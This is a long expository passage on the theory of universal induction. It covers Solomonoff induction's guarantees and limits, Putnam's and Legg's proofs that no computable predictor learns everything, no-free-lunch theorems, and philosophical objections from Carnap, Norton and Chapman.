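Suppose the data come from a program of k bits. That program always fits the evidence, so the reasoner gives the whole sequence a probability of at least 2^−k. The same calculation limited the gambler's losses with a billion advisers, but here every program is an adviser. The probability of the sequence is the product of the probabilities of its bits, so the penalties for the bits, measured as negative base-2 logarithms of their probabilities, add up to at most k. The credences the reasoner gives to wrong bits therefore add up to at most k ln 2, or about 0.69k. In the toy case, if "print 0 forever" is the true source, those credences are 4/15, 2/11 and 1/9. They sum to 0.56, which is below the limit of 1.39 for a two-bit program.

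Solomonoff later proved a similar result for random sources. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, state it as follows. If a program of k bits computes the true distribution P, then

expected total of (M(0 | past) − P(0 | past))² ≤ k ln √2 + a constant

where the total runs over all predictions, however many there are, and ln √2 is about 0.347. The constant doesn't depend on the data. For a source with a program of 1,000 bits, the total expected squared error is at most about 347, leaving the constant aside. A credence that is off by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total, so the reasoner can be that far off about 34,700 times on average, and no more.

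The theorem assumes that the source is computable and that the reasoner can calculate M exactly. It doesn't assume that observations are independent or that the source behaves the same way throughout. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* states that M(x) is at least 2^−K times the probability that any computable forecaster gives to x, where K is the forecaster's Kolmogorov complexity. This inequality gives an even broader result, that Solomonoff's reasoner falls behind the forecaster by at most K bits in total logarithmic score, whatever the source. The reasoner is therefore a serious candidate for a universal method, since its hypotheses already include every specialised forecaster that anyone could program.

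But K can be large. Suppose a program predicts rain or no rain each day from the record so far, and its shortest version fills one megabyte, or 8 million bits. Under the inequality, Solomonoff's reasoner could do worse than this program by one bit a day for about 22,000 years. That is a worst case, and earlier evidence can greatly lower the limit. Rathmanner and Hutter describe a source that repeats one image with a complexity of about a million bits. The limit on errors is very large at first, but it falls once the reasoner has seen the image, because it then needs only a short instruction to copy it.

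The theorem also limits only the total error, not when the errors will occur, as Lattimore and Hutter (2011) point out in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. No computable schedule can supply the timing, because according to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the credence in the correct bit approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function. Small errors keep returning at moments with short descriptions, such as the millionth observation.

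A further problem arises when only some of the bits matter. Bauwens and Kuznetsov imagine a reasoner that sorts video files into colour and black-and-white. The sorting rule is simple, but a program that generates realistic films is not, and the standard bound on prediction error depends on the complexity of both together. They prove a better bound for the labels alone. If a k-bit program does the sorting within a fixed time limit, the squared errors on the labels add up to at most roughly the cube of k, times a constant that depends on the time limit. For computable patterns in general, they could prove only a bound that grows exponentially with k, and the unsquared errors can add up slowly to any amount. A weather forecaster faces the same problem, since it has to predict rain but not every pixel of the satellite images.

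### Why nobody can compute it

A program could search for a counterexample to a conjecture the superintelligence has not proved, printing a 0 if it finds one and nothing otherwise. The program's weight belongs in M(0) only if the conjecture is false. The superintelligence could run the program for a century and still not know whether to include that weight.

The reasoner can run all programs in parallel and add each one's weight to a running total when it prints a 0. The total rises towards M(0), but the reasoner can't tell how close it is. With a procedure for calculating M(0) to any precision, the reasoner could wait until the total was less than 2^−n below M(0). Any n-bit program that had not yet printed a 0 would then never print one, because its weight of 2^−n would push the total above M(0). The procedure would therefore settle the conjecture, along with every other question about whether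 a program ever prints anything. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem shows that no procedure can answer them all.

Predictions are harder still to approximate, because each is a ratio of such totals and can rise or fall as the totals increase. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, notes that some procedures reach the right value in the limit but needn't get closer at every step. A superintelligence that doubled its computing time therefore couldn't be sure that its prediction had improved. This weakens the expectation that good AI designs will tend towards Solomonoff induction as computing power grows, because even if that holds in the limit, it implies little about any particular finite machine.

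### Whether two such reasoners would agree

Suppose a second toy machine has the same four programs, but "print three 0s, then 1s forever" takes two bits and "print 0 forever" takes five. After three 0s, a reasoner that uses this machine has a credence of 8/9 that the next bit is a 1, while a reasoner that uses the original machine has a credence of 1/9. They use the same method on the same evidence but draw opposite conclusions, because the length of a hypothesis depends on the programming language.

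Neth connects this to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An emerald is "grue" if someone has already observed it and it is green, or if nobody has observed it yet and it is blue. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, but if all emeralds are grue, the next one will be blue. "All emeralds are green" seems simpler than "all emeralds are grue", but it is longer in a language that has "grue" as a basic word and has to define "green". Solomonoff induction therefore favours green only if the reasoner already has a language suited to green.

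Defenders of the method reply that the choice of machine makes only a limited difference. One universal machine can run another's programs by using a translator, which is a program of fixed length. If the translator takes c bits, a hypothesis is at most c bits longer on the new machine. This is the invariance theorem, and c is the invariance constant. Suppose c is 1,000 and the true source takes 1,000 bits on one machine. It then takes at most 2,000 on the other, so the limits on total squared error are about 347 and 693. These limits imply that reasoners using the two machines will have credences that differ by a half or more an average of at most about 8,300 times.

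A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 extends this to predictions about the whole future. Suppose two reasoners have priors P and Q, and Q gives positive probability to every event that P does. Then P gives probability 1 to the largest difference between their probabilities for any event shrinking to zero as they update on the same evidence. If P and Q rule out exactly the same events, each reasoner is certain that they will come to agree. Neth applies this to Solomonoff priors, whose weights for any string differ by at most a constant factor, so neither prior rules out anything the other allows.

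The two reasoners who watched a coin land tails nine times don't meet this condition if they keep watching forever. The one that treats every sequence of tosses as equally probable is certain that half the tosses will be tails in the long run. The other treats every proportion of tails as equally probable, so it assigns zero probability to the proportion being exactly one half. They may therefore never agree, however much evidence they share.

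Even two Solomonoff priors can fail to converge on some sequences, though the theorem gives those sequences a combined probability of zero. A superintelligence also has limited time to answer, so it must rely on a finite record, which leaves room for disagreement. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that, for any continuation of a short record, one can choose a machine that predicts it. They propose putting everything else the reasoner knows, perhaps all of science, in front of the record. This helps if the reasoner chose its machine without the question in mind. But even a long record doesn't ensure agreement about the next bit, because a machine on which "green until today, then blue" has a very short program will still predict blue after any number of green emeralds.

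The obvious solution is to use only natural machines, but *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) calls formally identifying them the most important open problem in the field and probably the hardest. Averaging over all universal machines doesn't avoid this problem. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) finds that such averages produce the same class of priors as single machines.

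Real reasoners would need computable approximations, and Neth argues that these lose the guarantee of agreement. Each computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and two approximations may rule out different sequences. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem then doesn't apply, and the reasoners might even move towards total disagreement as they share more evidence. Designers could require every approximation to rule out the same sequences, but the reasoners would then agree partly because they shared an assumption about the world that Solomonoff's method was meant to avoid.

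The merging theorem also assumes that both reasoners see the same evidence, but an agent that chooses its actions partly determines what it observes. AIXI, the best-known model of such an agent, combines Solomonoff's prior with a rule for choosing the most rewarding actions. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that an unlucky choice of machine can make AIXI misbehave drastically, and they know of no invariance theorem that would limit this effect.

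### The Blockhead objection

Ngo makes a different objection in *Against strong bayesianism*, which would hold even if everyone agreed on a machine. He borrows the philosopher Ned Block's example of Blockhead, an imaginary AI that consists of a giant lookup table. In Ngo's version, the table lists the best action for every sequence of inputs that takes less than a million years to observe, so Blockhead acts exactly like an ideal superintelligence for that long. But Ngo argues that studying Blockhead wouldn't help us understand advanced AI, because looking up an entry is nothing like reasoning.

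Ngo thinks the same of Solomonoff's reasoner, which simulates every possible universe and discards those that conflict with the evidence. It never has to invent a hypothesis, choose which possibilities to ignore, or discover a new implication of something it already believed. In a dialogue Ngo wrote, a literal-minded character called Alice tries to imitate this ideal. She proposes to stop learning from old evidence, to take seriously the idea that a demon is deceiving her, and to make each of her hypotheses describe the entire universe. Her Bayesian friend Bob tells her all of this is silly or impractical for a finite mind. Frequentists also give the advice that Bob does endorse, such as starting from base rates and updating often.

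One commenter replied that the same argument would rule out much of science. Thermodynamics describes the limit of infinitely many particles, and computer scientists compare algorithms by their running times as inputs grow without bound, yet both approaches are useful for finite systems. Another commenter thought that people should be surprised when such limits are useful and should check them in each new field, since the fastest multiplication algorithms for enormous matrices are useless for matrices of practical size. Ngo admitted that he had no general rule for telling good idealisations from bad ones. He worried that people overrate untested idealisations because proofs are the only thing that looks like progress.

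The comparison with thermodynamics favours Ngo on one point. Physicists can estimate how far a litre of gas departs from the infinite limit, and the difference is tiny. For Solomonoff induction, the corresponding gap depends on the complexity of the data's source and the choice of machine, and it can be larger than all the data a reasoner will ever have.

His objection is much weaker if Solomonoff induction is used as a standard for judging other methods. Blockhead's table would make an excellent answer key even though it doesn't show how reasoning works. And we can rank real methods by how close they come to a limit that none can reach, as we do with engines and the Carnot limit.

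Nobody can compute Solomonoff's answers exactly, so any ranking of models against them has to be indirect. The minimum description length principle ranks models by the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to encode the data with its help. If one model takes 100 more bits to describe than another but saves 0.2 bits on each of 1,000 observations, its total is 100 bits shorter. The total also gives an upper limit on the ideal code length, up to a constant. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) proves that, for every computable Bayesian model meeting some technical conditions, the ideal code is longer than the model's own code by at most a fixed amount, which accounts for describing the model. Under further conditions, the paper separates this fixed amount from a term that grows with the logarithm of the sample size and depends on the model's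 effective number of parameters.

Another commenter on Ngo's essay gave a practical example. He worked on a company's spelling and grammar checker and realised that its tangled code was multiplying a prior by a likelihood. Colleagues had fitted two exponents in the formula to data, and he could think of no good reason why their values differed. He investigated and found that part of the test data had been used in training. Correcting this improved the checker. This is one person's account, and it supports Bayes' rule rather than the sum over all programs, but it shows how an ideal can help someone find a fault even if it doesn't specify how to build the system.

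Solomonoff induction thus supports the conclusion that a real reasoner could in principle use a single rule to learn any computable pattern without knowing the subject in advance. It also supports the conclusion that a method that fits the data only by adding complexity has to save more bits than the added complexity takes to describe. But it doesn't support the conclusion that a superintelligence would run one procedure, as Rathmanner and Hutter's comparison with chess shows. Searching every line of play to the end would give perfect moves, but no computer can finish the search. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched only part of the tree and relied on rules for judging chess positions. Those rules aren't part of the definition of perfect play, and they wouldn't help with other tasks, such as forecasting rain.

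## Proofs that no computable method can learn everything

Solomonoff induction learns every computable pattern, but no machine can carry it out. Hilary Putnam's 1963 proof against Carnap shows that no computable method can learn all of these patterns. People often cite this proof and its successors as a reason to expect many specialised methods of inference rather than one general method.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

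A simple way to predict a string of bits is to bet on whichever bit has come up more often so far, and on 0 if there is a tie. This majority predictor gets every bit of the sequence 101010… wrong, although the pattern is obvious. Before the first bit the count is tied, so it bets on 0, but the bit is 1. It then bets on 1, but the next bit is 0. The count is now tied again, so the same two errors repeat. An alternating predictor, which starts with 1 and then always bets on the opposite of the last bit, gets every bit right.

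The same construction works against any computable predictor. The first bit is the opposite of what the predictor predicts before seeing any bits, and each later bit is the opposite of what it predicts from the bits so far. A computer can carry out each step, so the sequence is computable, and the predictor is wrong about every bit. Another computable predictor can predict the whole sequence correctly by running the program that generates it. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument because it resembles Georg Cantor's proof that no list includes every infinite sequence, in which he altered the entries along the diagonal of a table.

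A predictor that states credences does no better. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that one can choose each bit so that the predictor's credence in it is at most 0.5. With a logarithmic score, the predictor then loses at least one bit per prediction to a rival that knows the sequence. Predicting at random doesn't help either, because a program can work out which bit the predictor is less likely to choose.

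Putnam required an adequate inductive logic to be computable and to detect any computable pattern eventually, since scientists could detect it. One of his examples was a row of objects in which those at prime-numbered positions are red. According to *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018), Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider such a law. He wanted to consider only laws in which each item depends on a fixed number of items just before it. A computable method can meet this weaker requirement, because a program can list all the deterministic laws of that kind and try them in turn. But a method that considers only those laws will never learn the pattern of primes.

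Another possible response is to require only that a method do nearly as well as any computable predictor, rather than that it learn every computable sequence. Sterkenburg's 2026 chapter shows that a weighted mixture of all computable predictors meets this requirement, for the same reason that the gambler who combined a billion advisers stayed close to the best one. But the mixture also learns every computable sequence, so by Putnam's argument it can't be computable, and no one could use it.

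Solomonoff's reasoner has the same problem, even though a program can approximate its predictions. A machine with a deadline needs a rule for when to stop approximating. If a program can follow that rule, the machine is an ordinary computable predictor, so it fails on some sequence. Sterkenburg concludes that no universal method can meet both requirements, even approximately.

### How much a powerful predictor must contain

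Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, used Putnam's argument to bound the complexity of a sequence that defeats a given predictor. He counts a predictor as learning a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, and he measures both predictors and sequences by their Kolmogorov complexity. A program can produce the sequence that defeats a predictor by running a copy of the predictor and reversing each answer. If the instruction to reverse the answers takes c bits, the sequence is at most c bits more complex than the predictor.

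If a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, the sequence that defeats it must have complexity greater than n, so the predictor's own complexity must be greater than n − c. For example, a predictor that learns every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits must take about a million bits to describe, even if it has unlimited time and data.

Simple predictors can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, "always predict 0" learns a sequence that opens with a billion random bits and continues with 0s forever. But no simple predictor can learn all sequences of even moderate complexity.

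Legg also proves that about n bits are enough. Some number h of the programs with at most n bits print forever, and his predictor has h written into it. After k bits of data, it runs all the programs in parallel until h of them have printed at least k + 1 bits. It then picks the first of these, in a fixed order, whose output matches the data, and predicts that program's next bit. Once k is large enough, only the h programs that print forever can print that much, and the data have ruled out those that print the wrong sequence. For n = 1,000, writing down h takes at most about 1,021 bits, including the bits that mark where the number ends. The search procedure adds a fixed number of bits.

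The only special knowledge this predictor has is the number h. If h is too high, the predictor waits forever for programs that never print enough. If h is too low, the predictor may leave out a slow program that is generating the data. No general procedure can calculate h for every n, because such a procedure would solve the halting problem. One could write down a candidate predictor for each possible value of h and be sure that one of them works, without knowing which.

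Once n is large enough, it is also impossible to prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. Given a consistent system of axioms that can express this claim, a program could search through all the proofs in the system and print the first predictor for which it finds a proof of the claim. The program would have to contain only the axioms, the search procedure and n, and even if n is a million, writing it takes only about twenty bits. If the search succeeded, this short program would be a description of the predictor, so the predictor's complexity would be low. But Legg's first result shows that its complexity must be about n or more. For large n this is a contradiction, so the search never succeeds. For reasonable choices of axioms and machine, Legg estimates that such proofs become impossible once n is on the order of 1,000. He concludes that developing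 very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

The missing proof, however, is of a very strong guarantee, which covers even sequences that take an extremely long time to compute. Legg shows that these sequences are the source of the difficulty. One short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to reach the nth bit, for all large n. After seeing n bits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and predicts the next bit using the first program whose output matches the bits so far.

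With unlimited time, a single simple method can learn every pattern that is reasonably quick to compute. But it might need about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps to predict the next bit after 100 bits of data. The original argument still applies to a predictor with limited time. Reversing a prediction takes almost no computation, so the sequence that defeats the predictor takes only slightly longer to compute than the predictor takes to run.

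### Better methods but no best one

Computer scientists use the term "no-free-lunch theorems" for results like Putnam's. In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, Belot (2020) distinguishes measure-relative results from absolute ones. A measure-relative result shows that methods perform equally well on average under some weighting, or measure, of the situations a learner might face. An absolute result needs no weighting. Putnam's is absolute because it shows that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence, however likely or unlikely the predictor is to meet that sequence.

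Belot proves that for every predictor there is another that learns an entirely different set of sequences. He reverses every prediction to get what he calls the predictor's "evil twin". Exactly one of the two is right on each bit, so they can't both stop making mistakes on the same sequence. For example, the majority predictor's twin predicts whichever bit has appeared less often so far, or 1 if there is a tie, so it predicts every bit of 101010… correctly.

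For every predictor, another also learns everything the first one learns and more. For instance, one can combine the majority and alternating predictors by following the majority predictor until it makes a mistake, then the alternating predictor until it makes a mistake, and so on. Once either predictor stops making mistakes, the combination makes at most one more, so it learns every sequence that either one learns. Belot uses the same idea to add an infinite list of new sequences to what a computable predictor can learn, if one program can generate the whole list.

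Some methods are still better than others, despite these results. The combined predictor is strictly better than either of its parts because it learns more. Putnam had drawn the same conclusion, in a passage that Belot quotes: "there cannot exist a cleverest learning machine", because one can always build another that learns everything the first can and something more.

Belot also argues that any predictor fails to learn far more sequences than it learns. Once a predictor has stopped making mistakes, the data so far determine all its later predictions, and therefore the rest of the sequence. There are only as many finite records as there are whole numbers, so a predictor can learn at most that many sequences. The sequences it fails to learn form a larger infinity. He proves related results for predictors that may keep making mistakes as long as the proportion of mistakes shrinks to zero,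 and for predictors that output probabilities.

The comparison is less discouraging than it sounds, because almost all infinite sequences are incomputable. Even an ideal predictor that learned every computable sequence would fail on the larger infinity of incomputable ones. If both the predictor and the sequence have to be computable, there are as many successes as failures, and Belot needs a more technical notion of size to say that failures are more common. These counts don't measure how often a weather forecaster will be wrong, unless the weather is like a typical sequence in the set.

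### Wolpert's theorem

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem concerns supervised learning, in which an algorithm sees the correct labels for some items and has to guess the labels of the rest. The result depends on the probabilities assigned to the possible labellings. If all labellings are equally probable, every algorithm has the same expected error rate on the unseen items, which is 50% when there are two possible labels.

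Suppose there are four photographs, each of a cat or a dog, and the algorithm has been given the labels of three. Of the 16 possible labellings, two agree with those labels, and they differ only on the fourth photograph. All 16 were equally probable at the start, so these two are equally probable now, and any guess about the fourth has an even chance of being right. For the same reason, the reasoner who treated all 1,024 sequences of ten coin tosses as equally probable still had, after nine tails, a credence of 1/2 that the tenth toss would be tails.

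Wolpert's later article *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) applies the theorem to people who choose between algorithms. Two scientists who choose from the same set of favourite algorithms in different ways are in effect learning algorithms themselves, so the theorem gives no prior reason to prefer one scientist's hypothesis to the other's. Under its assumption, a large collection of algorithms with a careful rule for choosing between them is no better than a single bad algorithm.

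This makes the theorem a poor argument for specialised methods. If all labellings are equally probable, knowledge of the subject is useless too, because nothing observed is evidence about anything else. Lattimore and Hutter point out that, under the uniform assumption, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one even after 1,000 years of blue skies. A specialist can beat a generalist only if some patterns are more probable than others, and the generalist may be able to use that fact too.

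Sterkenburg, who wrote *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) with Peter Grünwald, draws the weaker lesson that every learning algorithm needs restrictive assumptions, which help it in some circumstances and make it fail in others. He adds that the precise result depends on how one defines a learning problem and success, and that sufficiently weak definitions do allow a free lunch.

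### Simplicity as a general assumption

Lattimore and Hutter replace the uniform distribution with Solomonoff's prior, so that labellings with short programs are more probable. They prove that some algorithm then does better than chance, at least when the set of items is large and only a fixed number of labels are missing. The algorithm only has to guess that the missing labels are 1 when every known label is 1. The labelling with a 1 everywhere is simple, and so probable enough to raise the algorithm's average performance above chance. They call the result "extremely weak" because the advantage may be tiny.

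Their stronger result is about an algorithm that chooses the simplest labelling that fits the known labels. Suppose there are n items, the algorithm sees the labels of a small fraction θ of them, and the correct labelling has a complexity of K bits. When n is large and the items themselves are easy to describe, the share of mistakes on the rest is at most roughly

2K / (θn)

With a million items, 10% of them labelled, and a labelling of 1,000 bits, this is 2%, leaving aside some constants.

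The labelled items have to be well chosen. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, the items are the 16 strings of four bits, and each string's label is its first bit. If the algorithm sees labels only for the eight strings that start with 0, the simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong about the other eight. Tossing a coin to decide which items to label usually avoids this problem.

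This is a good answer to Wolpert's theorem but not to Putnam's argument, because the algorithm has to find the simplest labelling, and no program can do that in general. Lattimore and Hutter suggest substituting ordinary compression software, but any such substitute misses some patterns that the ideal version would find.

They concede that a preference for simplicity is a bias, but consider it a universal one that favours no style of structured problem over another. Sterkenburg doubts that Solomonoff's method works because it prefers simplicity. The proof that it learns every computable pattern requires only that each pattern have some positive weight, and many weightings that ignore simplicity meet that requirement. The weights still affect how fast a reasoner learns, since it can lose more on a pattern that starts with less weight. Giving short programs more weight is justified only if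 the patterns a reasoner meets tend to be simple.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested the assumption that all datasets are equally probable. A standard compression program reduced a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, compared with 837 megabytes after the researchers shuffled it. Under the uniform assumption, the chance of compressing a dataset of that size so far would be less than one in 10 to the power of 1.29 billion, so the assumption is clearly false for such data.

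The team then used image-recognition networks on tables of data about subjects such as airline delays and online clicks. These networks are designed for images, in which neighbouring pixels tend to be related. The researchers turned each feature in a table into a pixel, which produced images with no meaningful spatial pattern. The networks still predicted well on new rows. To explain this, the researchers used a bound on how much worse a model can do on new data than on the data used to fit it:

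gap ≤ √[(ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Here P is the model's prior weight, n is the number of examples, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. Simpler models have more prior weight and so a smaller gap. The trained networks compressed so well that the bound came close to their actual error rates. This suggests that their success comes mostly from a general preference for simplicity rather than from anything specific to images.

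Language models showed a similar bias toward simple sequences. The researchers generated sequences of numbers from formulas that used addition, multiplication, integer division, the number 2 and the position i in the sequence. The formula (2 + i) × i, for example, gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They measured a sequence's complexity by the size of the smallest formula that generates it. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned exponentially lower probability to sequences as their complexity rose. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, assigned simple sequences more probability than much smaller versions did. Even untrained GPT-2 networks, whose weights were random, produced simple repeating strings much more often than complex ones.

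The experiments don't show that one method is enough for everything. Researchers already used most of the datasets to test learning algorithms, so the datasets may be easier to learn than the problems a superintelligence would face. Goldblum and colleagues also point out that transformers, the kind of network behind GPT-3, can do only a limited amount of computing on each input. This limit prevents transformers from carrying out many simple algorithms, including some that would predict well.

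Their example of a "single learner" also shows how hard it can be to count methods. GoogLeNet, a small image network, did better on small datasets, and ViT-B/16, a larger one, did better on a large dataset. The researchers averaged their outputs, with a penalty for relying on the larger network. The combination worked well on both kinds of dataset, so nobody had to choose between the networks by hand. One could equally describe it as two specialists and a rule for weighting them.

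A system can also choose between specialists automatically without much test data. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that with 20,000 test examples, one could pick the best of 100 million models and be 99% confident that its error rate on new data would be less than 3.4 percentage points higher than on the test examples. (The formula above gives 2.4.) This assumes that the new data come from the same source as the test examples.

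### From no best method to many methods

A program that runs many methods and chooses between them is itself a single computable method, so Putnam's argument applies to it too. A superintelligence therefore can't avoid failing somewhere by combining methods in this way. For example, if a program combines the majority and alternating predictors by switching between them after every mistake, a short calculation produces the sequence that defeats it.

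| Bits so far | Predictor in use | Prediction | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | majority | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | alternating | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | majority | 1 | 0 |
| 110 | alternating | 1 | 0 |
| 1100 | majority | 0 | 1 |

The sequence continues 11001100…, and the combination is wrong every time. That is worse than either of its predictors does alone, since the majority predictor is wrong about three bits in four and the alternating predictor about two in four. A third predictor, which always guesses the opposite of the bit before last, is right from the third bit onwards. If it were added, the larger collection would still fail on another sequence. Better rules for weighting the predictors can limit how far a combination falls behind the best of them, but they can't make it learn every computable sequence.

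Legg proves a more general version. He considers a predictor that, at each step, copies whichever predictor shorter than n bits has made the fewest mistakes so far. There is a sequence on which this predictor is always wrong, so the one it copies is wrong at every step too. Because there are only finitely many predictors shorter than n bits, each of them makes infinitely many mistakes, and none learns the sequence.

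Putnam thought that scientists could avoid the limit his proof describes. They propose hypotheses over time, and at each point they can accept the earliest one that fits the data. If anyone proposes the true hypothesis, this procedure will eventually settle on it. Putnam saw this as an advantage over Carnap's approach, in which the evidence alone determines the predictions.

Sterkenburg, building on work by Kevin Kelly and colleagues, replies that the advantage depends on where the hypotheses come from. If a program generates them, the program and the rule for accepting hypotheses together form one computable method, which fails on some sequence. If they come from a source that no program can imitate, perhaps the creative intuition of scientists, a Bayesian could use the same source. Putnam's procedure is better understood as an architecture, a recipe that can produce, for any computable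 pattern, a computable method that learns it. Bayesian updating on a chosen list of hypotheses is an architecture with the same property. A superintelligence could therefore keep to one architecture without ruling out any computable pattern in advance, although any list of hypotheses programmed into it would omit some patterns.

Legg's theorem supports the conclusion that a powerful predictor must contain a lot of specific information. To learn every sequence of complexity up to n, a predictor needs about n bits that it can't get by observing the sequence. But the theorem doesn't require the predictor to divide this information among many methods. Legg's own predictor consists of one short search procedure and one very long number. A million bits could also take the form of a thousand specialised programs of 1,000 bits each, or the weights of a single network.

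The theorem also applies only to a predictor that must learn every sequence up to some level of complexity. A weather forecaster doesn't need to learn sequences that no atmosphere will produce, and the sequence it can't learn may be one of these, because the weather doesn't depend on a copy of the forecaster's program. Failure is more likely against a rival who has such a copy and can act on its predictions. How much built-in information a superintelligence needs therefore depends on which patterns it will meet and how much time it has to find them.

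## Whether inductive reasoning has one form

Putnam's argument applies only to computable methods, so it wouldn't limit a reasoner with unlimited computing power. But even with unlimited computing power, one form of inductive reasoning might not be correct everywhere. Some critics of a universal method think good inferences depend on facts about their subject matter. Others think probability can't express everything a reasoner needs to.

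### Carnap's continuum of methods

Carnap's family of methods from 1952 contains infinitely many ways to predict from the same sample. Suppose a reasoner has drawn n items, each of which belongs to one of k types, and n_j of them belong to type j. Then

credence that the next item belongs to type j = (n_j + λ/k) / (n + λ)

The reasoner can set λ to any number from zero upwards. The parameter works like a number of imaginary earlier draws, divided equally between the types. If eight of the first ten balls drawn from an urn are red and two are white, different values of λ give different predictions.

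| λ | Credence that the next ball is red |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| 2 | 9/12 = 0.75 |
| 20 | 18/30 = 0.60 |
| infinite | 0.50 |

At λ = 0 the reasoner uses the observed proportion as its probability, so after a single red ball it is certain that the next will be red. When λ is infinite, it never learns. The two reasoners who watched a coin land tails nine times were also using Carnap's formula. The one who stayed at 1/2 had an infinite λ, and the one who reached 10/11 had a λ of 2.

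The best setting depends on the urn. If S is the sum of the squares of the true proportions, the setting with the lowest expected squared penalty is

λ = (1 − S) / (S − 1/k)

whatever the size of the sample. For an urn that is 80% red, this gives about 1.8. For one that is 55% red it gives 99, and for one that is entirely red it gives 0. So to choose the best λ, the reasoner would already have to know the proportions that it wants to estimate.

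A Bayesian can treat λ as unknown. Each value above zero is equivalent to ordinary Bayesian updating from a different prior, so the reasoner can spread its credence over many values and update it on draws from a long series of urns. This is sensible if the urns resemble one another, but the reasoner has to know which things resemble one another, and Carnap's formula doesn't provide that information.

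### Norton's material theory

The philosopher John Norton thinks that no universal formula could determine how strongly evidence supports a conclusion. On his material theory of induction, that depends on facts about the subject.

His best-known example compares bismuth with wax. A chemist who finds that a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C can reasonably conclude that all bismuth melts at that temperature. Someone who melts a few samples of wax can't draw a similar conclusion, since beeswax melts at about 63°C and carnauba wax at over 80°C. Both inferences have the form "some As are B, so all As are B". The first is good because samples of a chemical element generally have the same physical properties, whereas "wax" refers to many different mixtures. The generalization about elements has exceptions too, because some elements have several solid forms.

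Norton (2025), in *Inductive Fallibilism in small-e empiricism*, adds that local rules are easier to repair. If all induction follows universal rules, one troublesome case forces revision everywhere. On the material theory, where the rules are local, a chemist who discovers a second solid form of an element must revise some beliefs about elements but can keep inferences about ravens.

Bayesians reply that background facts enter through the prior. Suppose a reasoner gives a credence of 0.95 to the hypothesis that all bismuth melts at one temperature, but only 0.05 to the same hypothesis about wax. If the hypothesis is false, a second sample has a one in ten chance of matching the first. When the second sample does match, Bayes' rule raises the credence for bismuth to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.1), or about 0.99, and for wax to only 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1), or about 0.34. The same rule therefore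 gives a strong conclusion about bismuth and a weak one about wax. The priors might themselves come from Bayesian updating on earlier experience with elements and mixtures.

Norton replies that the inference still depends on facts about chemistry. The calculation distinguishes bismuth from wax only because someone assigned a prior of 0.95 to one and 0.05 to the other. Deriving these numbers from earlier experience would also require a prior.

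Norton also denies that probabilities can always express how much support a claim has. Suppose a reasoner has no evidence about which of three rival theories is true. Norton thinks it should be as neutral about "the first or the second" as about "the first". But if it gives each theory a credence of 1/3, it has to give "the first or the second" a credence of 2/3, which seems to mildly favor that claim without evidence. In his view, probabilities are appropriate when facts about the subject make them so, as when someone draws balls from an urn at random.

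A Bayesian can answer that a reasoner who has to bet on the theories needs some number, and that 2/3 describes how it would bet. Norton's theory has a similar difficulty. Chemists concluded by induction that the elements are uniform, so on his account they needed further facts to justify that conclusion, and more facts to justify those. He compares these facts to the stones of an arch, which hold one another up. But if facts can support one another, it is hard to see why a Bayesian's priors can't do the same.

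The example of bismuth and wax therefore leaves room for a universal rule of updating, but it shows that a reasoner needs more than that rule. A superintelligence that had mastered Bayes' theorem but knew no chemistry would have no reason to treat bismuth and wax differently.

### Whether probability extends logic

Chapman objects that probability theory can't represent relationships between things, in *Probability theory does not extend logic*, an essay on his website Meaningness. He also grants on the site that probabilistic methods are indispensable in many technical fields, so he is disputing the claim that probability is a complete theory of rationality.

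Chapman compares three formal systems. Propositional calculus combines whole statements with "and", "or" and "not", but it doesn't represent their internal structure. It treats "all men are mortal", "Socrates is a man" and "Socrates is mortal" as three unrelated units, so the third doesn't follow from the other two. Aristotelian logic allows that inference, but it describes only the properties of one object at a time. Predicate calculus can also describe relationships between objects, and its quantifiers, "for all" and "there exists", can be nested, as in "every vertebrate has a father". Chapman accepts that probability extends propositional calculus to uncertain statements and, informally, extends Aristotelian logic, but he denies that it extends predicate calculus, "even if all computation were free".

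One of Chapman's examples concerns the belief that every vertebrate has exactly one father. DNA tests suggest a 0.99 probability that Arthur is the father of a creature named Edward, and the same probability that Harold is. The probability that Arthur and Harold are the same individual is 0.01. He asks how this evidence should change the general belief, and says the question is outside the scope of probability theory.

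The axioms of probability do give an answer if all three numbers take account of the same evidence and Edward is certainly a vertebrate. The probability that at least one of the two tests is wrong, or that Arthur and Harold are the same, is at most 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.03. So the probability that Edward has two different fathers is at least 0.97, and the credence in the general belief can be at most 0.03. The reasoner needs predicate logic to see that two fathers would contradict the general belief, but after that the axioms are enough. *Probability Does Extend Logic*, a reply to Chapman, similarly reports no specific problem in which probability could not give a logical conclusion, and attributes most of his complaints to notation and ambiguous English.

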